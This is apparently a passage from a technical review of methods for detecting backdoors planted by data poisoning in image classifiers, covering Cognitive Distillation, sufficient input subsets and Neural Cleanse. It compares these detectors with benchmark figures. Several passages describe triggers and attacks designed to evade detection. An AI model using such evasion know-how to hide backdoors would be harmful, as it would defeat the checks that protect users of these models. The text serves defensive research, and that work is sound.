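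| Activation clustering | Clusters among deep features | 82.60 | 73.21 | 51.96 |
| STRIP | Whether the label survives blending with other images | 78.61 | 75.96 | 32.88 |
| Spectral signatures | Outliers among deep features | 63.83 | 49.58 | 25.52 |

CD-L has the highest average on every measure. The Frequency detector's average covers only CIFAR-10, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. On the same eleven attacks, CD-L averages 95.55% on training data, about 11 points above the Frequency detector. Spectral signatures had a disadvantage because it requires the target class, which Huang and colleagues assumed the defender does not know.

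The results are most impressive for triggers that change an image's style. On DFST, Smooth and Nashville, STRIP was close to chance, with AUROCs between 52% and 59% on training data, whereas CD-L scored 89%, 91% and 98% respectively. Mask size can therefore identify poisoned images even when the trigger has no specific location. CD-L was not always the best detector on other attacks. For example, it scored 94.03% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, while STRIP scored 97.89%.

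Scores on test data were a little lower for most attacks. The biggest drop for CD-L was on CL, from 98.75% to 85.31%. One of the five CL networks classified only 53.6% of triggered test images as the target class, and CD-L's AUROC on that network was 65%. The drop may be due as much to the attack as to the detector, because when a trigger fails to change the label, there is no backdoor decision for the mask to isolate.

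### Why a high AUROC can hide many false alarms

CD-L's average AUPRC of 76.78% is far above the 5% expected from guessing, but it is much lower than the AUROC of 96.45% and hides large differences between individual networks. These are some of the CD-L results on training data:

| Attack and dataset | Network | AUROC (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
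| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-101 | 74.10 | 12.78 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 73.66 | 9.30 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.71 | 37.00 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 97.35 | 44.90 |

The first two rows show BadNets, the simplest of the attacks, on the same dataset in two networks. The trigger worked on every test image in both. CD-L separated clean and poisoned images perfectly in ResNet-18 but did poorly in PreActResNet-101, a much deeper network. Other methods detected the backdoor in the deeper network easily, with AUROCs of 99.58% for spectral signatures and 98.65% for STRIP. Huang and colleagues don't explain CD-L's failure, but it shows that a small, fully effective trigger doesn't guarantee an unusually small mask.

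In the last two rows, the AUROC is above 95% but the AUPRC is below 50%, because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 5% poisoning rate means 2,500 poisoned images and 47,500 clean ones. A detector that catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 2,250 poisoned images and 2,375 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged images would be clean.

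Those rates are realistic for Cognitive Distillation. When Hou and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 training data poisoned with BadNets, it flagged 89.5% of the poisoned images and 5.2% of the clean ones.

If the defender deleted every flagged image in this example, 250 poisoned images would remain among 45,375, a poisoning rate of about 0.55%. Whether that is enough to create a backdoor depends on the attack. Hou and colleagues found that WaNet succeeded 3.9% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but the face recognition backdoor described earlier needed only about 50 poisoned photographs among 600,000.

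A defender could reduce the false alarms by checking the labels, which the mask-size rule ignores. If the attacker relabels every poisoned image as the target class, all the hits will have the same label, while false alarms may be spread across all ten classes. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* gives the poisoned share of the target class as p/(q + p), where p is the poisoning rate and q is the class's original share of the dataset. With p = 5% and q = 10%, a third of the target class is poisoned. Within that class, the same detector would produce 2,250 hits and about 250 false alarms, so 90% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

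This works only if the false alarms are spread across the classes, but the drift towards one class described earlier could concentrate them.

### Lower poisoning rates

Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10%. CD-L's AUROC stayed high at every rate, though it dropped slightly for Blend, DFST, Smooth and WaNet at rates above 5%. ABL, activation clustering and spectral signatures were much more sensitive to the rate. Most of the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time at a 1% rate, so low rates are a practical concern.

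Even if the AUROC stays the same, finding each poisoned image takes more checking when the poisoning rate is lower. With the same hit and false alarm rates, about half of the flagged images are poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 15% at the 1% rate in the earlier example.

The comparison doesn't cover poisoning rates below 1%, and evidence from other methods suggests that rarer poisoning can be harder to detect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) examines detectors that judge whole models, not individual images. On BadNets, UNICORN's accuracy fell from a published 95% at a 5% poisoning rate to 54% at 0.1%, and BTI-DBF's fell from 100% to 72%. Detection by mask size may not weaken in the same way, because mask size depends on how the trained network responds to an image and not directly on how many training images were poisoned.

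### Using the ranking to remove a backdoor

A backdoor can be removed without correctly classifying every image as poisoned or clean. Huang and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by mask size, treated the 2.5% with the smallest masks as poisoned and the 70% with the largest masks as clean, and left out the rest. They then trained the backdoored network for five more rounds, raising its error on the first group and lowering it on the second. This is the unlearning procedure from ABL, which normally selects the images by their training loss.

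At a poisoning rate of 5%, the dataset contains 2,500 poisoned images and the first group contains 1,250 images. The procedure can therefore work well even if half of the poisoned images have masks of ordinary size, as long as the smallest masks belong to poisoned images. Averaged over 11 attacks and five architectures, selecting images by CD-L left the lowest attack success rate, followed by CD-F. CD-L also put the largest share of poisoned images in the first group and left the smallest share in the second.

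The procedure assumes that the dataset is poisoned, because it always selects 2.5% of the images. On a clean dataset, it would train the network to misclassify 1,250 ordinary images. A defender can use it to repair a network they already suspect, but not to find out whether the network had a backdoor.

### Independent comparisons

Later researchers have compared their own detectors with Cognitive Distillation. Li and colleagues tested CD-L on ResNet-18 networks. The poisoning rate was 10% for every attack except Adaptive-Blend, a version of Blend designed to escape detection, which used 1% or 2%. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of poisoned images that CD-L caught, then the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged.

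| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8 / 15.8 | 91.1 / 19.3 | 46.2 / 17.6 |
| Blend | 97.6 / 15.6 | 46.2 / 19.9 | 87.4 / 17.5 |
| Trojan | 99.9 / 16.1 | 96.7 / 19.4 | 98.5 / 15.0 |
| CL | 96.2 / 15.9 | 41.6 / 17.5 | 93.1 / 20.3 |
| WaNet | 86.3 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 18.2 | 57.7 / 15.1 |
| ISSBA | 96.5 / 15.7 | 70.5 / 19.7 | 97.8 / 13.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 43.2 / 16.7 | 2.8 / 15.8 | 33.1 / 17.6 |

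The CIFAR-10 results largely agree with those of Huang and colleagues. The seven detection rates average 88.5%, although Li and colleagues print 85.5%. The averages are much lower for GTSRB (50.3%) and Tiny ImageNet (73.4%). On GTSRB, Huang and colleagues tested only BadNets, one of the two attacks that CD-L still detects well there. Their near-perfect GTSRB score is therefore weak evidence about other triggers on that dataset.

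On GTSRB, CD-L flagged 3.1% of the images with a WaNet trigger and 18.2% of the clean ones, so unusually small masks were rarer among the triggered images. The same happened with Adaptive-Blend. In these cases the rule does worse than flagging images at random, which would flag both groups equally often.

Hou and colleagues also found that detection varied widely between attacks on CIFAR-10 training data. Cognitive Distillation had an AUROC of 98.0% on BadNets, 71.0% on WaNet and 76.7% on BATT, whose trigger is a spatial transformation of the image. The WaNet result is far below the 95.69% average that Huang and colleagues reported in the original paper, but the two groups tested different versions of the attack. Hou and colleagues used WaNet's "noise mode", which makes the attack harder to detect. Huang and colleagues left the training procedure unchanged and strengthened the warp, because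 the original settings were too weak without that mode.

Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival detector, which outperformed Cognitive Distillation in their tests. They had little incentive to find the best per-pixel penalty α for Cognitive Distillation, which depends on that setting. A poorly chosen α could explain part of the method's weakness on Tiny ImageNet, for which Huang and colleagues recommend no value. It is less likely to explain the weakness against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where recommended settings exist and the method detected BadNets well.

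Detectors of poisoned images often perform well against some attacks and poorly against others. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering caught 97.8% of images poisoned with BadNets, but 23.1% with WaNet and 9.3% with Narcissus. A detector's average over many attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against a particular unknown trigger.

Huang and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade their own detection rule, and those that partly evaded it were either less stealthy or had a lower attack success rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an attack in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* for which triggered images had larger masks than clean ones on CIFAR-10. On three other datasets, the mask sizes of triggered and clean images overlapped.

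## Clean networks that also decide on small, meaningless patterns

Huang and colleagues compared the masks of clean and triggered images only within backdoored networks, so their comparison doesn't show how much of an image a clean network needs. The best evidence on this comes from an older method, sufficient input subsets. When its inventors applied it to networks trained on clean data, about two dozen scattered pixels were often enough for a confident, correct label, although people could make little sense of them.

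### The search for a sufficient subset

Carter and colleagues start from a decision of the form f(x) ≥ τ, where f(x) is a number such as the probability of one class, and τ is a threshold that the user picks. A sufficient input subset is a small set of features (pixels, words or DNA letters) that keeps f at or above τ when average values replace all the other features. The procedure looks for a collection of subsets that have no features in common and meet three criteria:

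1. Each subset on its own keeps f at or above τ.
2. No smaller set inside any of the subsets does so.
3. With all the subsets masked out, the remaining features leave f below τ.

Testing every possible set of features would take too long, so the procedure uses backward selection. It runs the model with each feature masked in turn, then removes the feature whose masking leaves f highest. It repeats this until no features are left, recording the order of removal. It then restores the features, starting with the last one removed, until f reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset. If the rest of the input still reaches τ, the procedure searches it for another subset in the same way.

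Stopping the deletions as soon as f falls below τ would be quicker, but confidence can fall and then recover as more pixels are deleted. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a subset with a confidence of 0.700, but the full search continued past the drop and found a smaller subset with a confidence of 0.704.

Working backwards also helps with features that matter only in combination. If two pixels count only when both are present, a search that adds one pixel at a time gains nothing from adding the first.

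The drawback of backward selection is that it needs many runs of the model. With p features, the first round takes p runs, the second takes p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 runs to find one subset. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so it needs 524,800 runs, compared with 100 forward and backward passes for Cognitive Distillation. But backward selection doesn't need gradients, so it also works on a model whose internals are secret.

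### A worked example

The either-or rule from the first section can be written as f = max(x1·x2, x3). Feature 3 stands for a trigger, and features 1 and 2 stand for the fins and scales of a real fish. All three features equal 1, the filler is 0 and τ is 0.9. The first search goes as follows:

| Features left | f without 1 | f without 2 | f without 3 | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (a tie) |
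| 2, 3 | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | 3 |

Restoring feature 3 brings f back to 1, so the first subset is {3}. With feature 3 masked, features 1 and 2 still give f = 1, so the procedure searches again. Both are needed to keep f at 1, so the second subset is {1, 2}. No features are left, f is 0, and the procedure stops.

The tie in the first row affects the order in which the procedure finds the subsets. If it had removed feature 3 first, it would have found {1, 2} before {3}. The full collection is the same either way, but an auditor who stopped after one subset might see only the fish.

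The procedure can miss sufficient subsets that overlap. Suppose the rule is f = x1·max(x2, x3), which requires feature 1 and either of the others. Both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are sufficient, but after finding one, the procedure cannot reuse feature 1 to find the other. Carter and colleagues accept this because allowing overlaps could make the number of subsets unmanageable.

### What the procedure guarantees

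Carter and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that removing any single feature from a returned subset brings f below τ. The search always removes the feature whose loss lowers f the least, and the next smaller set it reached was already insufficient, so removing any other feature would have lowered f at least as much. The subset could still contain a sufficient set that is smaller by two or more features, because the search doesn't try every combination. The second criterion therefore holds only approximately.

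The second proposition is that masking the whole collection brings f below τ, unless the collection covers the entire input. This helps find backdoors because, if a trigger forces the target class whatever else is in the image, the procedure can't stop until it has masked at least part of the trigger. However, this holds only for the full collection, which may also contain subsets unrelated to the trigger, and the procedure doesn't identify which subset is the trigger. The procedure also returns nothing if the model makes the same decision on an average, featureless input.

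In early tests, the subsets often made sense. Carter and colleagues applied the procedure to 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The procedure's subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than those of the other methods they tried. The researchers also altered a handwritten 9 so that a network classified it as a 4. The change was hard to see, but the subsets contained strokes typical of a 4.

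### Confident labels from two dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, trained three standard networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10. For each test image that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they searched for one subset of pixels that kept its confidence at or above 99%. The average subset was between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

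They use the term overinterpretation for high confidence based on parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise. To test whether people could recognise anything, they showed four participants 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. The participants identified 19.2% of the images with 5% of the pixels left (about 51), compared with 10% for guessing, 40.0% with 30% of the pixels, and 68.2% with half of them. The networks classified the 5% subsets almost as accurately as whole images, although they had not trained on masked images either. Four people is a small sample, but the gap between their accuracy and the networks' is very large.

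Carter, Jain and colleagues tested whether overconfidence explained the result, since many networks are right less than 99% of the time when their confidence is 99%. They rescaled the networks' outputs so that confidence matched accuracy more closely, and most of the effect remained. The average subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence in that network.

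The original search would take about 4 billion runs of the network to find one subset of a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photograph. Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that uses gradients to rank the pixels and removes 100 at a time. With Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, the subsets that preserved 90% confidence averaged 9.1% of the image. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds, so an auditor who used one size threshold for every class could flag many clean images of bearskin hats.

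These networks had no planted backdoor, yet they produced the kind of pattern that might make an auditor suspect one. A small, meaningless pattern is therefore not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

### Whether the pixels carry real information

Carter, Jain and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real information about the class. To support this, they trained new networks on images containing only the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept, and tested them on images reduced in the same way. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images in percent.

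| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The new networks lost almost no accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Backward selection keeps the pixels that support the original network's prediction, in both training and test images, so a new network could learn to recover that prediction from which pixels were kept.

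The results for mixed architectures fit this explanation. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, which is better than a ResNet20 trained on whole images. A ResNet18 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 reached only 92.5%. In both cases, the accuracy was about the same as that of the network that had selected the pixels.

Randomly chosen pixels can't leak a prediction, so the last column is a fairer measure of how much information 5% of an image contains. Accuracy of 50% to 54% is about five times that of guessing, but far below 95%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained on a selected 10% of the pixels and 64.5% when trained on a random 10%, compared with 77.2% for whole images. Real photographs contain a lot of information in few pixels, but the near-perfect retraining results probably overstate how much.

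This problem doesn't affect the main finding, which comes from running the original networks on the subsets. Whatever the reason, those networks give confident labels to subsets of two dozen pixels.

### Patterns that depend on the network and the search

Other networks usually misclassify these subsets. Carter, Jain and colleagues tested 5% subsets that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy on a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start. Its accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16.

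This suggests a way to tell a trigger from an ordinary small pattern. Two networks trained on the same poisoned data should both learn the trigger, so a pattern containing it should work on both, while an ordinary small pattern usually would not. Carter, Jain and colleagues didn't test this on backdoored networks, and an auditor would need the training data to try it.

Averaging the outputs of several networks made the subsets larger and the classification more accurate. Carter, Jain and colleagues suggest that an ensemble needs several independent patterns at once. Randomly dropping 20% of the input pixels during training and testing also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about one percentage point on ordinary images and raised it by five on corrupted ones. Either change might make clean patterns easier to distinguish from triggers if the patterns for triggered images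 stayed small.

The location of the selected pixels depends partly on the search method. Many of ResNet20's selected pixels lay along the bottom edge of the image, but they moved towards the centre when Carter, Jain and colleagues broke ties between pixels at random. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search also selected more pixels near the edges than the original search did. On ImageNet, where the researchers used only the gradient version, the subsets were again concentrated near the edges. The search may have caused some of that concentration, so it is uncertain evidence that the networks rely on backgrounds.

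The size of the pattern depends on the search too. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* examines 15 ImageNet classifiers with a search that divides the image into blocks and refines the important ones. Its patterns only had to preserve the label, at any confidence, yet they covered 24% of the image on average for Inception v3. The gradient search preserved 90% confidence with only 9.1% of the image in a network of the same architecture. A looser requirement should normally give smaller patterns, so the difference in search is a likely cause, although the two studies also used different images and different trained versions of the network.

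In the same comparison of 15 classifiers, average pattern sizes ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. Patterns from the best networks of different architectures overlapped little, with averages between 0.14 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical patterns).

The two studies disagree about whether misclassified images have smaller patterns than correctly classified ones. Carter, Jain and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller patterns at every confidence threshold, even though the networks were less confident about those images. *I Am Big, You Are Little* reports the opposite for ImageNet, where misclassified images had patterns larger by about 2.6% of the image. The datasets, networks and tests all differ, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A successful backdoor trigger also produces a wrong label, so if ordinary mistakes have small patterns,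 a detector based on pattern size could confuse them with triggered inputs.

### Why Cognitive Distillation gives clean images larger masks

These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose method produced large, object-shaped masks for clean CIFAR-10 images. The backdoors in their networks probably don't explain the difference, because a backdoored network treats clean images much like an ordinary network does. There are at least three differences in what the methods measure.

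First, a sufficient input subset only has to keep one class's probability above a threshold, whereas CD-L, the version of Cognitive Distillation that preserves logits, is optimised to reproduce the scores of all ten classes. Suppose the winning class has a logit of 12 and the other nine have logits of 0, which puts the winner's probability above 99.99%. If a subset lowers the winning logit to 7, the probability is still 99.2%, so the subset passes a 99% test. CD-L would count the drop as a change of 5 and, with its CIFAR-10 setting of α = 0.01, would keep up to 500 more pixels, almost half the image, to avoid it. CD-L also penalises changes in the other nine scores, which don't affect the subset test as long as the winner's probability stays high enough.

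Second, the two methods fill in removed pixels differently. Backward selection always uses the same average colour, so it can select pixels that work only against that background. Cognitive Distillation changes the colour at every step, so its pattern has to work against many backgrounds. That should require more of the image, although evidence from other methods is mixed. Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output a sufficient subset of the input along with each prediction. For film reviews, the subsets averaged 29% of the text with a fixed filler and 50% with random fillers, but for handwritten digits, they were 24% of the image with a fixed filler and less than 1% with random fillers.

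Third, only Cognitive Distillation rewards smoothness. Backward selection has no such preference, so it is free to return scattered dots.

Bassan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. On standard ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, sufficient input subsets averaged 0.87% of the image, or about 9 pixels. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method, which uses gradients and a smoothness penalty as Cognitive Distillation does, averaged 60.7%, or about 620 pixels. The choice of method therefore changed the size about 70-fold. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference between the methods contributed, which would require running both on the same clean network and changing one element at a time.

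The findings are therefore compatible, because two dozen pixels can be enough for 99% confidence on a plain background, while reproducing every score on changing backgrounds takes much more of the image. If clean images need only two dozen pixels, a trigger can't need many fewer. Cognitive Distillation can detect triggers by size partly because its stricter test makes the masks for clean images large.

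### Whether a meaningless pattern is a faithful explanation

Carter, Jain and colleagues defend their strange-looking subsets by arguing that an explanation should show the patterns a network uses, even if those patterns look like nonsense to people. Methods that favour sensible-looking explanations may mislead people into trusting the network. This is a reasonable criticism of smoothness penalties, including the one in Cognitive Distillation.

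But their argument holds only if the network used those pixels to classify the whole image, and the subset test doesn't establish that. An image with 95% of its pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training data. The original networks did no better than guessing on random 5% subsets, so the subsets that work are rare. With more than 10^80 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, a search guided by the network's confidence may find one that works by accident.

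*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) tests this possibility with four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "Australian terrier". In all 20 cases, the gradient search found pixels in the photograph that produced the label with confidence above 90%. The network had not originally chosen these labels, so it can hardly have based its original decisions on those pixels. Four photographs are a small sample, but they show that a sufficient subset can exist for a label unrelated to the original decision.

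The subsets that Carter, Jain and colleagues found at least support the label that the network gave the whole image. A useful control would be to search for subsets that support the other classes as well. If those were just as small, the subset for the predicted class would do little to explain the network's prediction.

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the subsets preserve the label when the rest of the image changes. They altered the pixels outside each subset by a limited amount, choosing the changes most likely to alter the label. On CIFAR-10, the label survived for 84.6% of the sufficient input subsets and 92.4% of the much larger masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method. The small subsets did fairly well, but this test changes the original photograph only slightly, so it is much milder than replacing the rest of the image altogether. When they set the remaining pixels of handwritten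 digits to zero, only 46.1% of the subsets preserved the label.

One remedy is to include masked images in training, as Bassan and colleagues did with the networks that output their own subsets. On CIFAR-10, the subsets averaged 13% of the image and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. On ImageNet, they averaged only 0.46% and accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Unfamiliarity with masked images therefore can't be the only reason for tiny patterns. However, the training explicitly rewarded small subsets, so it may have caused the networks to rely on them. An auditor also can't apply this remedy to a finished network without changing the network under examination.

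### Several patterns per input, and the difficulty of finding the smallest

Recent work treats multiple minimal patterns as normal. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides each photograph into superpixels and collects as many minimal sets of them as its search can find. Each set must preserve 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem inside networks, where different groups of components can produce the same behaviour. It aims to recover all the minimal groups instead of just one.

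*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the usual search for a minimal pattern, which starts with the full input and deletes a feature whenever a check confirms that the remaining features are still sufficient. The resulting pattern has no redundant features, but it can depend strongly on the arbitrary order of deletion, as the first subset did in the worked example.

Finding the smallest pattern with certainty is much harder. As the first section noted, the problem is NP-complete even with one fixed filler, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Bassan and colleagues show that it is harder still if the label has to stay the same for every filler within a set range, because checking even one candidate then means showing that no filler in that range changes the label. This version belongs to the class Σ2P, which most computer scientists believe is harder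 than NP.

Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. For an input with n features and a fixed filler, Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a subset guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest one's size, for any ε above 0. Returning the whole input already comes within a factor of n, so an efficient method could guarantee little improvement over that.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) points out that when the remaining features are filled in at random, keeping more features can lower the probability that the network gives the same label. A pattern may therefore pass the test while a larger pattern that contains it fails. This makes it hard to find even a subset-minimal pattern, let alone the smallest one. Looking for necessary features instead doesn't avoid the difficulty, because finding the smallest set of features whose change alters a neural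 network's answer is also NP-hard.

For some simpler networks, which compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up, the number of checks needed to find the smallest pattern grows only in proportion to the number of features. Image classifiers don't work this way, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

These are worst-case results, and the search may be easier on typical photographs. But an auditor usually can't prove that a pattern is the smallest. If a search returns a large, sensible pattern, the same image may still have a smaller one that contains a trigger.

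## Neural Cleanse and the smallest pattern that forces a class

The methods described so far need a triggered image to reveal a trigger, but an auditor checking a finished network usually has only clean ones. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the network choose that class for any image carrying the pattern. A backdoored network should have one class with an unusually small pattern, because the trigger already forces the target class. The search also works on clean networks, which allows the comparison missing from the Cognitive Distillation experiments.

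### The search for each class

Neural Cleanse adds a pattern Δ to a clean image x through a mask m, using the stamping formula from the first section:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·Δ

A mask value of 1 means that the pattern replaces the pixel, whereas in Cognitive Distillation it means that the original pixel stays. For a candidate class t, the method chooses both m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is low when the network confidently labels x' as t. The second term penalises the mask size, and λ sets the balance between them.

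The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the images to class t. The same threshold applies to every class, which makes the mask sizes comparable. A single pattern also has to work on all the images. This excludes most adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a network misclassify one particular image.

A planted trigger sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest pattern that forces its target class. If a 16-pixel square forces that class on almost every image, the smallest pattern that does so can't have a mask size above 16. The trigger sets no such limit for other classes. The limit applies to the true minimum, though, and gradient descent may stop at a larger pattern.

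### The outlier test

What counts as unusually small depends on the network, so Neural Cleanse compares its classes with each other. Each class gets an anomaly index:

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

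Suppose a network has six classes with mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 97.5, and the distances from it are 77.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5. The median of these distances is 7.5, so the denominator is about 11.1. The smallest mask has an index of 77.5 / 11.1, or about 7, so the method flags its class. The next smallest has an index of 0.7. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would be only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, because its extreme size inflates the standard deviation.

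The test assumes that most classes are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes in a traffic sign network, the target classes no longer stood out reliably. The search still found a small pattern for each of them.

### Clean and backdoored networks compared

The main experiments covered six backdoored networks. Four had BadNets backdoors and classified handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) or faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). Their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the poisoning rate was between 10% and 20%. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognition networks from an earlier attack that used triggers designed to strongly activate particular neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

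In all six networks, the target class had an anomaly index above 3 and the smallest pattern. In the matching clean networks, no class had an unusually small pattern by this test. This is direct evidence that the planted backdoor, not a general feature of the data, made the target class's pattern small.

The test also flagged 23 uninfected classes in the YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of YouTube Face's 1,283 classes would have patterns small enough to be flagged by chance, so 23 false alarms are unsurprising. The clean version of the same network had none, which is harder to explain.

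### How closely recovered triggers match planted ones

The table compares the mask sizes of the planted and recovered triggers. For the last column, Wang and colleagues found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that each trigger affected most. The overlap is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

| Network | Classes | Planted size | Recovered size | Neuron overlap |
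|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the white square and roughly resembled it. Some pixels were missing, and in the networks that use colour images, many were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need. In PubFig, a pattern less than a third the size of the planted trigger was enough to force the class.

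In the two Trojan networks, the recovered pattern differed from the planted trigger in location and appearance, and was between a sixth and an eleventh of its size. It also affected mostly different neurons. Both patterns force the same class, apparently by partly different routes through the network.

Repairing a network against the recovered pattern does not always disable the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues tried to repair networks by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. In the GTSRB network, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer stopped both the recovered pattern and the planted trigger from working. In Trojan Square, the same treatment cut the recovered pattern's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time.

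Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues added the recovered pattern to some clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly trained each network on them. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Training on clean images alone left it above 93% in the BadNets networks, so the recovered pattern must have made the difference there. In the Trojan networks, clean images alone reduced it to 10.9% and 0%, so the repair of those networks is weak evidence that the recovered pattern matches the planted trigger.

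### The cost of searching every class

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class. For YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds and the full set took 5.2 hours. For the Trojan networks, a full analysis could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues reduced the YouTube Face time to 1.3 hours. They stopped every search early, then finished only the searches for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes as a comparison.

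Detection takes much more computation if a trigger works only on images from certain classes, such as a sticker that makes the network classify stop signs as speed limit signs but doesn't affect other signs. The auditor then has to search every pair of source and target classes, and YouTube Face has about 1.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues detected a backdoor of this kind in an MNIST network, which has only 90 pairs.

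Several backdoors for one class also require repeated searches. Wang and colleagues planted nine backdoors for the same class, each triggered by a white square in a different position, and one search found only one of them. They needed three rounds of searching and retraining to reduce the success rate of all nine below 5%.

Object detectors, which locate and label many objects in an image, make the search even larger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. In one round, teams had 10 minutes to check each detector, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours. The ODSCAN method took a few hundred seconds, partly because it selected likely class pairs in advance and concentrated on the objects whose labels were easiest to change.

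Identifying the target class before reconstructing the trigger also saves time, but this can pick the wrong class. InverTune uses a small adversarial patch to guess the target class in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *GARD* (2026) tests it on a backdoor that forces the answer "banana". InverTune correctly chose "banana" when the planted trigger was small, but it chose "screen" when the trigger was spread over the whole image, even though the backdoor still worked 93.77% of the time.

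### Triggers that are not small patches

The size test fails when the planted trigger needs as many pixels as an ordinary class's pattern. In GTSRB, the test could not detect white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. The search is also poorly suited to warps and colour filters because the stamping formula doesn't fit them.

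*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, which applies the mask to deep features instead of pixels. The method is based on the idea that a trigger can look different on every image and still set certain features to nearly the same values. FeatureRE trains a second network to transform clean images and simultaneously searches for a small set of features that the transformation sets consistently. The transformed image must stay close to the original, the chosen features must vary little between images, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. The method flags the network being tested if fixing those features forces the candidate class more than 80% of the time.

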